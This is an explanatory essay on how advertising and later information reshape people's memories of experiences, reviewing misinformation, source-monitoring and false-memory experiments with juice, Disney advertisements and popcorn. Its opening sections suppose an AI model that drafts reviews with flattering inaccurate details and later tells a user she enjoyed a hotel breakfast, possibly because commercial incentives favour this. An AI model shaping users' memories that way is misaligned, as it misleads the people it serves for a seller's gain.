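# Commercial Incentives for AI Assistants to Reshape Users' Memories of Experiences

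## How later information changes the memory of an experience

Memory shaping is a change in what a person remembers of an experience, whether or not anyone intended it. A friend's retelling, an advertisement or a photograph can cause it. AI assistants such as ChatGPT are a newer possible cause, because people use them to look back on trips and purchases as well as to plan the next ones. People decide whether to buy again partly by remembering the last time, so a hotel may profit when guests remember their stays as better than they were. A company that earns money by sending guests to hotels may profit too.

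Suppose lift noise woke a hotel guest on two of her three nights, and the breakfast buffet was empty by nine o'clock. A week later she asks an assistant to help her write a review. The draft describes a quiet room and a generous breakfast, both stock phrases of hotel reviews. She deletes the quiet room but leaves the breakfast. In spring she asks the assistant to plan another trip, and it proposes the same hotel, adding that she liked the breakfast there. This is memory shaping if she now remembers a generous breakfast, but not if she still remembers the empty buffet and only let a polite, inaccurate phrase stay in her review.

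The link between this guest's memory and anyone's income rests on several claims, and the evidence for them is uneven. Psychologists have shown since the 1970s that information received after an event can change what people report about it. Others have tested the effects of advertising, as in Braun's 1999 experiments with orange juice, and of altered photographs, and have checked whether people who misremember a product also rate it more highly. In some recent experiments, a chatbot supplied the misleading information. The claim that a company's revenue, or the target on which it trains an assistant, would favour answers with this effect is an inference. So is the claim that effects measured over days in a laboratory would last through months of ordinary use. Deliberate use of the effect by a company is so far only a worry.

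### Encoding, storage and recall

A memory of a hotel stay begins with encoding, when the brain turns what a person perceives into a lasting trace. Encoding is selective, so a guest may notice the lift because it woke her but never look at the carpet. During storage, some of what she encoded fades, and newer information can interfere with the rest. *An overview of the neuro-cognitive processes*, a review of research on true and false memories, calls this interference "retroactive interference" and places it in consolidation, when a new trace stabilises.

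Recall is a reconstruction. The guest assembles her account of the stay from the fragments she kept, her general knowledge of hotels and whatever she has heard since. According to *Cognitive and neural mechanisms underlying false memories*, a 2023 review, people can mix in features of similar or imagined events during recall, and can assign a true fragment to the wrong time or place. The guest might, for example, remember a good breakfast from another hotel as part of this stay.

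Words and pictures that a person encounters after an experience can change the memory of it at two stages. They can do so during storage, as when a hotel emails a guest photographs of its buffet the day after checkout, or during recall, through the wording of a question or a draft. An assistant that helps the guest write a review can influence her memory during recall. Once she has read the draft, it can also affect the stored memory before she next thinks about the stay.

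### The misinformation effect

Misleading information about an event can change what people later report remembering, which psychologists call the misinformation effect. They usually study it in three stages: people witness an event, receive partly wrong information about it, and are then tested on their memory of the event.

In the classic demonstration, *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, Loftus and Palmer (1974) showed 150 students a short film of an accident involving several cars. They asked 50 of the students how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, asked another 50 the same question with the word "hit", and asked the remaining 50 nothing about speed. A week later they asked all of them, among other questions, whether they had seen any broken glass. The film showed none, but 16 students in the "smashed" group said they had seen it, compared with 7 in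 the "hit" group and 6 in the group not asked about speed. The "smashed" group made more than twice as many errors as the "hit" group, though about two thirds of it still answered correctly.

Loftus and Palmer asked about glass to help decide between two explanations of an earlier result. In an experiment with 45 students, speed estimates had averaged 40.8 miles per hour after "smashed" and 31.8 after "contacted". The verb might have changed the memory, or it might only have led students who were hesitating between two numbers to choose the higher one. Broken glass had not come up in the first questionnaire, so a student who reported it was adding a detail that fitted a violent crash. Among students who estimated between 6 and 10 miles per hour, 27% of the "smashed" group and 9% of the "hit" group reported glass, so the verb made a difference even when speed estimates were similar. Loftus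 and Palmer proposed that people take in some information while watching an event and more afterwards, and that the two sets of information merge over time until nobody can tell which detail came from where.

Answering "yes" to a question about broken glass is still weak evidence of a changed memory, since a student could have reasoned that a smash usually breaks glass. Errors in free recall, where people describe an event in their own words without a list of answers, are harder to explain that way. Free recall is also closer to what a guest does when she writes a review. In *Shared memories of event details in the human brain* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 43 people viewed eight events as series of pictures and described them aloud. They then read accounts containing wrong details, which they believed came from other witnesses, and described the events again. The wrong details from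 the accounts were rarer than other errors in the first descriptions but more common than other errors in the second, although participants were told to report only what the pictures had shown.

An assistant can mention the same stay many times, in a draft, a summary and a travel plan, and this repetition can strengthen the effect on the user's memory. *Experimental and meta-analytic evidence*, a 2023 work on eyewitnesses, suggests that hearing a detail from several sources adds nothing beyond the repetition itself. If that result extends to assistants, one assistant repeating a detail could affect a user's memory about as much as several reviewers repeating it.

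### Source confusion and imagination

*Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) gives the most widely used explanation of why someone might mistake something she read for something she saw. In this account, memories carry no reliable label of their origin. People work out the origin when they remember, using qualities such as how much sight and sound the memory contains and how well it fits with what else they know. Their judgement is usually right, but it fails when a memory from one source has the qualities they expect from another. They then mistake something read, heard or imagined for something experienced, an error called source confusion. An encyclopedia entry also titled *Source Monitoring* gives the everyday example of deciding whether one took one's medication or only thought about taking it.

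Pictures of a person's own past are well suited to producing this error. Hellenthal, Howe and Knott (2016), in *It must be my favorite brand*, asked 50 students and university staff to choose one brand in each of 12 food categories, then photographed each person with their basket. A week later, the researchers showed participants the photograph with four of the brands replaced by competitors they liked less. To make sure participants looked at every item, the researchers asked the highest price they would pay for each one. The next day, participants took a surprise memory test on the original basket. They accepted 69% of the substituted brands as their own choices, and recognised only 30% of the brands that had been removed, compared with 95% of those left unchanged.

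The researchers then asked where each accepted brand had come from, and participants dropped more than half of their false recognitions. They still placed 32% of the swapped-in brands in the original basket, but they now placed 28% in the photograph only. People apparently had some of the information they needed but did not use it until asked, which is a reason for caution with any study that relies on yes-or-no recognition.

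Imagination can also supply the misleading material. In imagination inflation, picturing an event makes a person more confident that it happened. In a typical experiment, people rate how sure they are that various events happened to them in childhood, imagine some of those events, and then rate all of them again. Their confidence rises for the events they imagined. *Imagination and Memory*, a review of this work, reports that brief imagining is enough and that the effect appears without overt social pressure. The cause may be source confusion, in which people mistake a vivid image for a memory, or familiarity, in which an event feels known because they thought about it recently. The review leaves open which matters more. The hotel guest would be in a similar position if an assistant invited her to picture herself back on the terrace before she chose her next destination.

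### Four explanations for the same answer

If the guest said in September that the buffet was empty but says in March that breakfast was generous, a changed memory is only one possible explanation.

| Explanation | What has happened to the guest | What would help to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed memory | She noticed the empty buffet, and now a full one comes to mind | An account from before she read the draft contains the empty buffet |
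| Filled gap | She never registered the buffet, or had forgotten it, and the draft supplied one | The earlier account has nothing about breakfast |
| Updated opinion | She remembers the empty buffet, has learned that a delivery failed that day, and thinks better of the hotel | Her answers about the facts stay the same while her rating rises |
| Answer to please | She remembers the empty buffet and says what she thinks the questioner wants | The effect fades when she has a reason to be accurate or does not know who is interested |

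Psychologists have argued longest over whether the misinformation effect comes from changed memories or filled gaps. McCloskey and Zaragoza (1985) argued that misleading suggestions leave the original memory as available as before. They removed the suggested detail from the usual test, so that people chose between the true detail and a new one. If the suggestion had damaged the memory, misled people should have done worse than others on this test too, but they did not. In *The Fate of Memory*, Loftus, Schooler and Wagenaar (1985) granted that the hypothesis was plausible but replied that the test might not settle the question.

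Brain imaging has since given some support to a third position, that the true and false versions both persist and compete. Shao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-stage neural pattern similarity in the hippocampus predicts false memory*, first confirmed the effect in behaviour. A day after reading false details, people chose them on 41% of the relevant questions and chose wrong answers they had never seen on 9%. The team then scanned the hippocampus, a brain structure central to forming memories, in 57 other people as they saw the events, read the false accounts and took the test. When people chose the false detail, the scans showed, on average, traces of both the original and the false version. The trace of the original should have been absent if misinformation had filled a gap or overwritten it. Averages over many pictures cannot establish that any particular memory survived, and the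 whole procedure took little more than a day.

For the guest, the difference determines whether the original memory can be recovered. She remembers a full buffet whether her memory of the empty one is gone or is still stored but no longer the one she recalls. Only in the second case could a warning or an old photograph bring it back. Experiments with warnings suggest that such recovery is often possible. *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event* (2026) cites a large body of work in which people make fewer errors once they learn that an account may have contained mistakes. Warnings can help even when they come after the misinformation, though they seldom remove its effect completely.

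Updated opinions need separate treatment because there is nothing wrong with them. A guest who learns why the buffet was empty, and forgives the hotel, has reasoned well. Researchers can tell the difference only if they ask about the facts and the judgement separately, and one can change without the other. *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment* (2026) raises the possibility that a juror misattributes a detail without the error affecting the verdict. In the basket experiment, people's average liking for the swapped-in brands they accepted rose from 6.26 to 6.87 on a ten-point scale, and their stated likelihood of buying them rose by about the same amount. Hellenthal and colleagues found that only the buying rating rose reliably more for these brands than for the swapped-in brands the same people had rejected. They did not test whether anyone later bought the brands.

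The same experiment offers a little evidence that participants were not just answering to please the researchers. Six participants suspected that something was wrong with the photograph, and five of them accepted none of the swapped-in brands. People who were playing along with what they guessed the researchers wanted would have accepted the brands. But six people is a very small sample, and a guest chatting with a courteous assistant may feel more pressure to agree than a student pressing keys in a laboratory.

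### Remembering, believing and keeping notes

A false memory is a recollection of something that did not happen, or that happened differently. A person can also hold a false belief about the past without recollecting the event. *The effects of false feedback on state memory distrust* (2025) uses first birthdays to illustrate belief without recollection, since people believe they celebrated them but remember nothing of the day. Some people also have vivid recollections of events that they no longer think took place. What other people say changes beliefs more easily than it changes recollections. The guest who reads that she liked the breakfast may therefore come to believe it long before she pictures a full buffet, and that belief may be enough to make her book the hotel again.

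Studies have not always kept the two apart, and the rates of false memory they report depend on whether they do. In some experiments, researchers tell adults about a childhood event that never happened, such as getting lost in a shopping mall, and see whether they come to remember it. A systematic review, *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, noted that definitions of false memory vary greatly between studies. In a later reply to critics, *False Memories and Free Speech*, the reviewers wrote that an average of 15% of participants appeared to develop a full false memory. Scoboria and colleagues re-rated the transcripts of eight such studies using their own criteria, and placed 11% of participants in their strictest category and another 9% in the next strictest.

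Even these figures assume that the event never happened, which is hard to verify decades later. *Current state of 'lost in the mall'* (2025) describes a reanalysis in which half of the people classed as having full false memories had reported similar experiences that may have been real, such as getting lost somewhere else. Without a record from the time, researchers can't tell a false memory from a true one that nobody else shares.

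There is also little reason to apply the rate of one kind of error to another. *Do cognitive abilities reduce eyewitness susceptibility to the misinformation effect?* (2024) points out that different kinds of false memory correlate only very weakly, so people who are prone to accept wrong details about a witnessed event are not especially prone to remember invented childhood events. The guest's generous breakfast is a wrong detail about a real hotel stay, so the experiments with film clips and shopping baskets are a better guide to her case than the shopping mall experiment.

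Companies that make assistants also use the word "memory" for the notes and past chats that an assistant keeps about a user, here called stored memory. Either stored memory or the user's own memory can be wrong while the other is accurate. In the hotel example, the guest may clearly remember the empty buffet while the assistant's notes list the breakfast among the things she likes, because the notes came from her review, which came from the draft. Correcting the notes would not change what she remembers, but if the error stays, the assistant will keep telling her in later travel plans that she enjoyed the breakfast.

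## Advertising seen after a product has been used

Post-experience advertising reaches people after they have used a product or lived through an event, as when a hotel keeps advertising to past guests or a juice maker to people who have already drunk its juice. Marketing researchers had mostly studied the expectations that advertisements create beforehand. In *Postexperience Advertising Effects on Consumer Memory*, Braun (1999) asked how an advertisement affects the memory of a product that someone has already tasted. In her version of the three-stage misinformation experiment, participants tasted a drink instead of watching a film, saw an advertisement instead of receiving a misleading account, and then took a taste test.

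### Two experiments with orange juice

In the first experiment, 150 students tasted orange juice. Some got good juice, some got medium juice, and some got bad juice that Braun had spoiled with salt and vinegar. Half the students then saw advertisements for the juice. At the end, everyone received five samples, ranging from worse to better, and picked the one they thought they had drunk at the start.

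Of the students who saw advertising, 26% picked the right sample. Braun reports 46% for those who did not, but her table shows 34 correct answers among 70 people, which is 49%. The discrepancy is too small to affect the argument. Guessing among five samples would be right 20% of the time, so the students who saw advertising did only a little better than chance, and even those who saw none remembered the taste poorly.

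Students misled by the advertising were about as confident as those who chose correctly, and they bet about as much on their answers. A student's confidence would therefore have been a poor guide to whether her memory had changed.

Accuracy doesn't show the direction of people's errors, and a seller gains only if they remember the product as better than it was. The favourable memory error is the gap between what a person remembers and what somebody recorded at the time, counted as positive when it favours the seller. It can be calculated from Braun's table for the students who drank the bad juice, which was sample 2. The choices of the 24 who saw no advertising averaged 2.21, an error of 0.21 steps, and those of the 27 who saw advertising averaged 3.33, an error of 1.33 steps. Advertising therefore added 1.12 steps on a five-step scale.

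A difference that large is unlikely to come from chance in how people were assigned to the groups. Even if the choices in both groups had been as scattered as random guesses, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of its chance variation) would have been about 0.4 steps.

It is less certain that the advertising pulled people towards better juice. One of the other samples was worse than sample 2 and three were better, so if people forgot the taste and guessed, their choices would average 3. An advertisement that only confused the students would therefore also have raised their average from 2.21 towards 3. The observed average of 3.33 is slightly higher, but 27 people guessing blindly would average 3.33 or more about one time in eight.

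Popular accounts of the experiment tend to overstate its results. Chicago Booth's *Accentuate the Positive*, an article on Shapiro's economic model of advertising and memory, describes people who remembered the juice "as tasting good". Their average choice was near the middle of the range, so it seems more accurate to say that they remembered bad juice as mediocre.

The second experiment gives some evidence that the advertising did more than confuse people. One group again saw the advertising on the day they tasted the juice, and both groups tried to identify the juice a week later. If the advertising had only made people guess more, the group that saw it should have been less accurate. Instead, 38% were right in both groups, and the group that saw the advertising still tended to choose better juice.

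Braun also had the students choose between the brand and an unknown rival. Among those who had drunk the bad juice, 85% chose the brand if they had seen the advertising and 54% if they had not. It is odd that the students who had seen no advertising were close to indifferent after drinking bad juice. They may have remembered little of the taste by then.

| Result | Without advertising | With advertising |
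|---|---|---|
| Picked the right sample, same day | 46% (49% by the counts in Braun's table) | 26% |
| Average sample chosen after drinking sample 2, same day | 2.21 | 3.33 |
| Picked the right sample, one week later | 38% | 38% |
| Chose the brand after drinking the bad juice, one week later | 54% | 85% |

In the first experiment, the advertisement came soon after the juice and soon before the memory test, so either interval might have mattered. In the second, it came soon after the juice but a week before the test. Braun added a follow-up in which it came a week after the juice and just before the test. The follow-up matches the case of the hotel guest who asks an assistant in spring about a stay in September, since she reads the assistant's description long after the stay and just before searching her own memory.

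Comparing these schedules is risky because the students came from separate experiments. Among those who saw advertising, 26% were right on the same day and 38% a week later. Memory of the advertisement may have faded faster than memory of the taste, or the second group may have been better at the task or luckier. Only an experiment that randomly assigned people to the schedules could settle how the effect changes over time.

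### What changed in the students

Braun attributes this effect to a form of source confusion she calls "instant source-forgetting". The advertisement's language and images mix with the person's memory of the taste, and within minutes the person can no longer tell them apart. Braun suggested that over time the advertising material becomes part of what the person knows about the brand and influences later purchases.

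All four explanations for the guest's changed story about her breakfast could also apply to the juice. The least likely is that the students answered to please someone. A student who knowingly picked a better sample out of politeness would have had a reason to bet less on it, but the misled students bet as much as the others. But a study of this size could have missed a modest difference.

The matching task also helps to separate memory from opinion, because a student who has come to think well of a brand can still recognise the sample with vinegar in it. A rating of the juice would not have separated the two. Brand choice doesn't separate them either, although it is the result closest to a sale. Advertising persuades people to buy things they have never tried, so it could have raised the brand's share from 54% to 85% without altering anyone's memory of the juice. To show that memory was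 responsible, Braun would have needed to find that the students whose memories had shifted were also the ones who chose the brand, and that they chose it because of the shift.

The hardest explanation to rule out is that the advertisement affected only students who had forgotten the taste. Taste is difficult to remember, and only 46% of the students without advertising answered correctly. If some of them remembered the taste and the rest guessed blindly, then roughly a third remembered, since 32.5% plus a fifth of the remaining 67.5% makes 46%. If the advertisement had affected only students who had forgotten, the third who remembered would still have answered correctly, so accuracy would have stayed above 32%. It fell to 26%, which suggests that some students lost, or could no longer reach, a memory they would otherwise have used.

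This is a weak argument for changed memories. The shortfall is about six percentage points, with a chance error of about nine. People with a faint memory also don't guess blindly. They hesitate between two neighbouring samples, and allowing for that would lower the estimate of how many truly remembered. Braun's results are compatible with an advertisement that mostly fills gaps in memory when people remember little, and a hotel would profit from that effect too.

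In *MAPping the Frontiers*, a review of consumer research, Johar, Maheswaran and Peracchio (2006) added to Braun's account by suggesting that motivation probably plays a role alongside source confusion. People like their opinions and memories to agree, so someone who has just formed a good impression from an advertisement may search her memory for experiences that fit it. Johar and colleagues offered no new data for this conjecture. They also described earlier work by Park and Hastak, in which people with a reason to be careful searched their memories more thoroughly but showed no sign of bias in their search.

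Outside the laboratory, source confusion should affect people whatever they hope to find, while a wish for consistency should affect them most when they have something at stake. A guest who spent a lot on a hotel and recommended it to her sister has such a stake. The students in Braun's experiments had paid nothing for the juice and had no reason to defend it. If Johar and colleagues are right, experiments with free samples may understate the effect on real customers. But customers who were disappointed and complained at the time have a stake in remembering how bad things were.

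The evidence also has more ordinary weaknesses. All the participants were students, they drank a small amount of one product, and the group behind each comparison for a single juice was small. Several of the p-values are weak, meaning that if advertising had no effect, chance alone would fairly often produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. The fall in accuracy on the first day is the best-supported finding. The tendency to remember a better juice a week later is more interesting commercially, but the evidence for it is weaker.

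### False details that people notice

An advertisement can praise a product in general terms, as advertisements for juice do, or it can include a detail that does not match what the customer experienced, which researchers call a false cue. *How and When Advertising Can Influence Memory for Consumer Experience* (Braun-LaTour, LaTour and colleagues, 2004) reports three experiments that used false cues. Braun, by then publishing as Braun-LaTour, wrote the paper with Loftus, whose car-crash study had helped to establish the misinformation effect.

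The researchers first had to address an objection to their method. If a false detail makes people read an advertisement suspiciously, experiments with false details reveal little about ordinary advertising. They found that people who failed to notice the false detail processed the advertisement much as other people processed one with a true detail. An unnoticed false detail is therefore a fair stand-in for the truthful or merely flattering details in real advertisements, so these experiments need to track whether people notice it.

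Detection also seems to have protected the few participants who grew suspicious in the shopping basket experiment by Hellenthal and colleagues. The hotel guest would surely notice if a draft review praised a swimming pool the hotel didn't have, and she might then stop trusting the rest of the draft. Praise for a generous breakfast is more likely to distort her memory, because hotels often serve one and she did eat some breakfast there.

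An advertiser who wanted to change memories would therefore do best to suggest a plausible, slightly better version of the experience. Vague praise can do this even when nobody designed it to deceive. For example, "guests love our breakfast" can be true and still lead someone who found an empty buffet to remember a better one.

### Advertising before use and advertising after it

An advertisement seen before a product is used can also change the experience itself. A person who has read that a juice is fresh may look for freshness in the first sip, and a good advertisement can soften the judgement of a disappointing product. The customer then accurately remembers an experience that the advertisement helped to create. Memory shaping happens after the experience is over and changes only the recollection of it. If a researcher had asked for a verdict straight after the first sip, the answer would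 already reflect the influence of an earlier advertisement but could not reflect that of a later one.

In *Transforming Consumer Experience* (2005), Braun-LaTour and LaTour varied whether the advertisement came before or after the juice and how long the interval between them was. According to Champlin, Riling and Jasper's summary in *Individual Differences in Orange Juice Evaluation*, an advertisement after the experience can "reconstruct" memory, while one before it can "contaminate" memory. Both the order and its combination with the delay mattered. A seller would therefore have reason to consider an advertisement's timing as well as its content.

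Favourable information that people receive after using a product does not always help the seller. *Shall I Tell You Now or Later?* describes experiments in which people learned something good or bad about a product either before or after consuming it. Information given beforehand moved their judgements towards it (assimilation), so they liked the product more if they had heard good things. Information given afterwards moved their judgements away from it (contrast), so good news made the same experience seem worse.

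The contrast effect is the opposite of what Braun found, and the two results have not been reconciled. They may involve different kinds of information. Juice advertising supplies words and images for a taste, which a person could later mistake for her own impressions. A fact about quality, such as a high ranking, doesn't describe a taste, but it may set a standard that an ordinary juice fails to meet. The results also rest on different measures. Braun's students had to identify the juice they had drunk, whereas the contrast effect appeared in people's evaluations. Someone could judge a juice more harshly and still remember its taste accurately.

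If this reading is right, the guest might react in opposite ways to two messages from the same hotel. A description of warm bread and coffee on the terrace could become part of her memory of the stay. An announcement that the hotel has won a prize for its breakfast could remind her of the empty buffet and make her feel cheated. No experiment has compared the two kinds of message after a real stay, so this remains a guess. Even so, a company cannot assume that every flattering message after a purchase will improve what customers remember.

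### Replication

There appears to be no published direct replication of Braun's 1999 experiments. FORRT's online atlas of replication attempts listed 38 studies from the *Journal of Consumer Research*, which published Braun's paper, but hers was not among them. Its absence is not evidence that the result is false, since the atlas may have missed an attempt or nobody may have tried.

Later writers have sometimes treated the matter as settled. Introducing a study of suggestion and white wine, Mantonakis (2013) cited three papers as "ample evidence" that advertising after consumption can alter how people remember and evaluate it. Braun was first author of two of them, including the 1999 paper, and the third, by Cowley and Janus, came from a different team.

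Champlin, Riling and Jasper, at the University of Toledo, made the only known attempt to replicate the 2005 study of timing. They gave 151 people a deliberately unpleasant orange juice from an invented brand called Orange Grove. Participants saw an advertisement before or after the juice, either immediately or after a delay, and two control groups made six conditions in total. Everyone evaluated the juice and tried to identify the sample they had drunk. The team also examined whether people who use one hand for everything respond differently from people who use both, because earlier research had linked handedness to memory.

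Champlin and colleagues found that people's choices of sample varied with the order of juice and advertisement (p = 0.032) and with the combination of order and delay (p = 0.041). They described the 2005 findings as replicated "but not completely". They presented the work as a poster while still collecting data, and called the study under-powered, meaning it had too few participants to detect the effects reliably. It had about 25 people in each of its six conditions.

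The two p-values are also less informative than they look. They come from chi-square tests, which test whether groups distributed their choices differently, not whether any group leaned towards better juice. An advertisement that only confused people could produce the same result. The poster includes several other comparisons by handedness, which makes it more likely that one or two would fall below 0.05 by chance. Champlin and colleagues described one further result as significant at p = 0.059, which is above the usual threshold. Some international participants also said how much they liked the juice with salt and vinegar, so they could have had a good opinion of Orange Grove without seeing an advertisement.

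The basket experiment is better independent support for the broader idea because a different team ran it with a different method. But its participants did not see an advertisement, and it tested their memory of brands on packages, not of how anything tasted.

Without a direct replication, the best guide to how far to trust Braun's result is how well similar research has replicated. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to repeat positive findings from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. For about 49% of the papers, the new study found a statistically significant effect in the same direction. The rates were between 42.5% and 49% in business, economics and psychology, the fields with more than 20 replicated papers each. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.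 For about one paper in ten, the replication found a significant effect in the opposite direction, which is relevant here because this literature already contains both assimilation and contrast effects.

Consumer research may have a worse replication record than that. Of the 38 studies in the FORRT list, 24 have only failed replications among their labelled outcomes, 7 have mixed results and 7 have successes. Motoki and Iseki (2022) tried to replicate ten influential findings on marketing and the senses, and fully succeeded with two. One of the failures was the finding in *The "Visual Depiction Effect" in Advertising* (Elder and Krishna, 2012) that the way an advertisement orients a product can help people imagine using it. Researchers may choose to repeat findings they already doubt, so these proportions probably exaggerate the problem across the field.

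Unlike many of the findings on such lists, Braun's result is an application of the misinformation effect, which many laboratories have found with films, pictures and written accounts. It would be strange if advertisements were exempt, so it is reasonable to expect advertising to have some effect on memory in the direction Braun reported. This does not make the reported size of 1.12 steps reliable, since that figure comes from 51 people on one day.

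A replication would need more people than Braun had. If the shift shrank by the same proportion as the median effect in the 2026 project, it would be about 0.45 steps. If people's choices varied as much as random guesses, researchers would need about 160 people in each of the two groups that drank the bad juice to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of that size. Braun had 24 and 27 people in those groups.

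## Advertising that creates memories of experiences that never happened

The students in Braun's experiments had all drunk the juice, so the advertising could only alter or fill in their memory of something they had done. Nostalgic advertising could go further, because it invites people to look back on experiences that some of them never had. In a published lecture, *The advertisers are coming for your childhood*, Loftus (2001) gave the example of Stewart's Root Beer, which reported that many adults seemed to remember drinking its root beer from bottles as children, although the company had sold it only at soda fountains until about ten years earlier. They may have drunk another brand from bottles. We can't tell from this anecdote whether advertising played any part, because nobody knows which advertisements these people saw or what they drank as children.

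### Meeting Mickey Mouse and Bugs Bunny

Braun, Ellis and Loftus (2002) tested the idea in *Make My Memory*, using advertisements for Disney theme parks. In their first experiment, 107 American undergraduates rated how sure they were that each of 20 events had happened to them in childhood. One event was meeting a favourite television character at a theme resort and shaking hands. A week later, some students saw a Disney advertisement that described a day at the park through a child's eyes and ended with a handshake with Mickey Mouse. The others saw an advertisement unrelated to Disney. The students imagined themselves in the scene, wrote down how it made them feel, and later rated the 20 events again.

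According to Bonsor's study guide, *Reconstructive Memory Research (OCR GCSE Psychology)*, 90% of the Disney group and 47% of the control group became more confident that they had shaken hands with Mickey Mouse. A gap that wide is very unlikely to be due to chance. But many American children have shaken hands with Mickey Mouse, and Loftus acknowledged that the advertisement might have revived true memories instead of creating false ones.

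In the second experiment, the researchers showed each of 167 undergraduates one of three Disney advertisements. Two featured characters the students should not have been able to meet. One was Bugs Bunny, who belongs to Warner Bros. and does not appear in Disney parks. The other was Ariel, the heroine of *The Little Mermaid*, whom the researchers chose because she did not exist when the students were children. The third advertisement, the control, gave only factual information about the resort. Bonsor reports that confidence in having shaken hands with the character rose for 78% of the Bugs Bunny group, 76% of the Ariel group and 62% of the control group.

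Because the control group's figure was also high, only the extra 16 and 14 percentage points in the other two groups can be attributed to the character advertisements. Someone who starts at "definitely did not happen" can only stay there or move up, and a rise of one point on the ten-point scale counts as much as a rise of five. Thinking about Disney twice in a week may also have made a childhood visit feel more familiar. If the three groups were about the same size, the 16- and 14-point differences each have a standard error of about nine points, so neither would be very surprising if the advertisements had no effect. The 43-point gap in the first experiment is much stronger evidence that an advertisement can raise confidence, but only the second experiment tested events that never took place.

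Some students could also have really met one of these characters. Disney released *The Little Mermaid* in 1989, when students aged about 20 at the time of the experiment would have been around ten, so a few could have met Ariel late in childhood. Costumed Bugs Bunnies have greeted visitors at Six Flags, a rival chain of American parks. A student who met one there and later remembered meeting him at Disney would have moved a real meeting to the wrong park. This would still be memory shaping, but a smaller change than inventing the whole encounter.

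A person can also become more confident that an event happened and still think it probably did not. In *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, Brewin and Andrews found that across studies that asked people to imagine childhood events or gave them false feedback about their past, belief in the events rose slightly, but people still thought them unlikely. So to learn how many students had come to believe they had met Bugs Bunny, the researchers had to ask them whether it had happened.

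### How many people said they had met Bugs

Far fewer people said the meeting had happened than became more confident that it had. In *Make-Believe Memories*, a 2003 award address, Loftus reports that 16% of those who saw the fake advertisement said so, which is about nine people if a third of the 167 students saw it.

The University of Washington's *I tawt I taw a bunny wabbit at Disneyland* (2001) describes a separate experiment that Pickrell and Loftus ran that year with 120 people in four groups. One group read an ordinary Disneyland advertisement, and another read the same advertisement in a room where a four-foot cardboard Bugs Bunny happened to be standing. A third group read a fake advertisement about meeting Bugs and shaking his hand, and the fourth read the fake advertisement in the room with the cardboard rabbit. Afterwards, 30% of those who had only read the fake advertisement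 said they remembered or knew that they had met Bugs at Disneyland, compared with 40% of those who had also seen the cardboard rabbit. With about 30 people in each group, that difference is about three people, too few to show that the cardboard figure added anything.

"Remembered or knew" combines two different answers. Pickrell explained that people who remembered could recall meeting Bugs and shaking his hand, while people who knew had no such memory but were sure it had happened. The 30% is therefore an upper limit on how many people in that group had a false memory, because it also counts those who only had a false belief about the past.

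| Study | What people saw | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braun, Ellis and Loftus | Bugs Bunny advertisement | Any rise in confidence | 78% (62% of controls) |
| Braun, Ellis and Loftus | Bugs Bunny advertisement | Said they had met Bugs | 16% |
| Pickrell and Loftus | Bugs Bunny advertisement | Remembered or knew they had met Bugs | 30% |
| Pickrell and Loftus | The advertisement and a cardboard Bugs | Remembered or knew they had met Bugs | 40% |

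Repeating the advertisement may raise these percentages. Loftus cites two follow-up studies by Grinley (2002) in which people saw fake Bugs Bunny advertisements several times. In one study 25% accepted that they had met him, and in the other 36% did. Both figures are higher than the original 16%, but they come from separate studies, and Pickrell and Loftus got 30% without repeating the advertisement.

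Some of the people who said yes may have been reasoning instead of remembering. ABC News' *Bugs Bunny Study Reveals Memory's Malleability* (2001) reports that everyone in Pickrell and Loftus's experiment had visited a Disney park and thought the researchers worked for Disney. A company ought to know which characters appear in its parks. If it shows Bugs Bunny outside the Magic Kingdom, a person who dimly recalls meeting several characters there might sensibly conclude that he was one of them. She would be wrong, but only because she trusted a normally reliable source.

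The details people gave are harder to explain this way. Among those who recalled meeting Bugs, Loftus reports, 62% said they had shaken his hand and 46% remembered hugging him. A few remembered touching his ear or tail, or hearing him say "What's up, Doc?" The handshake could have come from the advertisement, but people seem to have added the hug themselves. The percentages could come from a group of as few as 13 people, so they are evidence that such recollections occur but not a reliable measure of how common they are.

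People exposed to the advertisements also linked Bugs to other parts of Disneyland. Some participants in Pickrell and Loftus's experiment reported seeing him with Mickey Mouse or in the Main Street Electrical Parade, neither of which the advertisement mentioned. In Grinley's research, people who had seen the fake advertisements rated Mickey and Bugs as more closely related than before. This is weak evidence about memory, because seeing Bugs in a Disney advertisement gives people a new reason to connect the two.

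Most people who saw the advertisements did not claim to have met Bugs Bunny. When Loftus's team showed one to the actor Alan Alda, he later rejected the idea because he knew that Bugs was a Warner Brothers character, not a Disney one. People rarely know a fact that rules out an ordinary experience described in an advertisement. An invented meeting with Mickey Mouse, for example, would be much harder for them to reject and for researchers to prove false.

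### Popcorn that nobody could have bought

An advertisement for an invented product avoids part of this problem, because nobody can have tried the product before the experiment. Rajagopal and Montgomery (2011), in *I Imagine, I Experience, I Like*, used one to study what they called the false experience effect, in which an advertisement that stirs the imagination leads someone to believe they have tried a product. That belief then influences their attitude toward the product much as real experience would.

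Scientific American's *Ads Convince Consumers of Nonexistent Experiences* describes an experiment in which 100 volunteers looked at print advertisements for "Gourmet Fresh", a popcorn that the researchers had invented and attributed to Orville Redenbacher's, a well-known American brand. Some volunteers read a vivid description with "big white fluffy kernels", while others read a plainer one. Some also ate popcorn that carried the invented name. A week later, the researchers asked the volunteers whether they had tried Gourmet Fresh.

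People who had read the vivid advertisement without eating anything were twice as likely to believe they had tried the popcorn as those who had read the plain one. Scientific American adds that these believers were as confident as the people who had eaten some. Inside Science's *Advertising Can Warp Your Memory* (2011) makes a stronger claim, that people who only read the vivid advertisement were just as likely to report eating the popcorn as people who had eaten it. The mistaken readers could be as confident as the eaters even if they were a small minority. But for readers to report eating it as often as eaters did, either most readers must have been wrong or many eaters must have forgotten. Neither account gives the percentages, so they leave the size of the effect unclear.

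Inside Science reports that the effect was much smaller when the researchers kept the product name and the vivid description but replaced Orville Redenbacher's with an invented brand. This fits one of the two conditions that Rajagopal and Montgomery identified, which is how plausible it is that the person has tried the product. Anyone who has eaten Redenbacher's popcorn can easily suppose that one of the bags was Gourmet Fresh, but they have no past experience with an invented brand to support the same belief.

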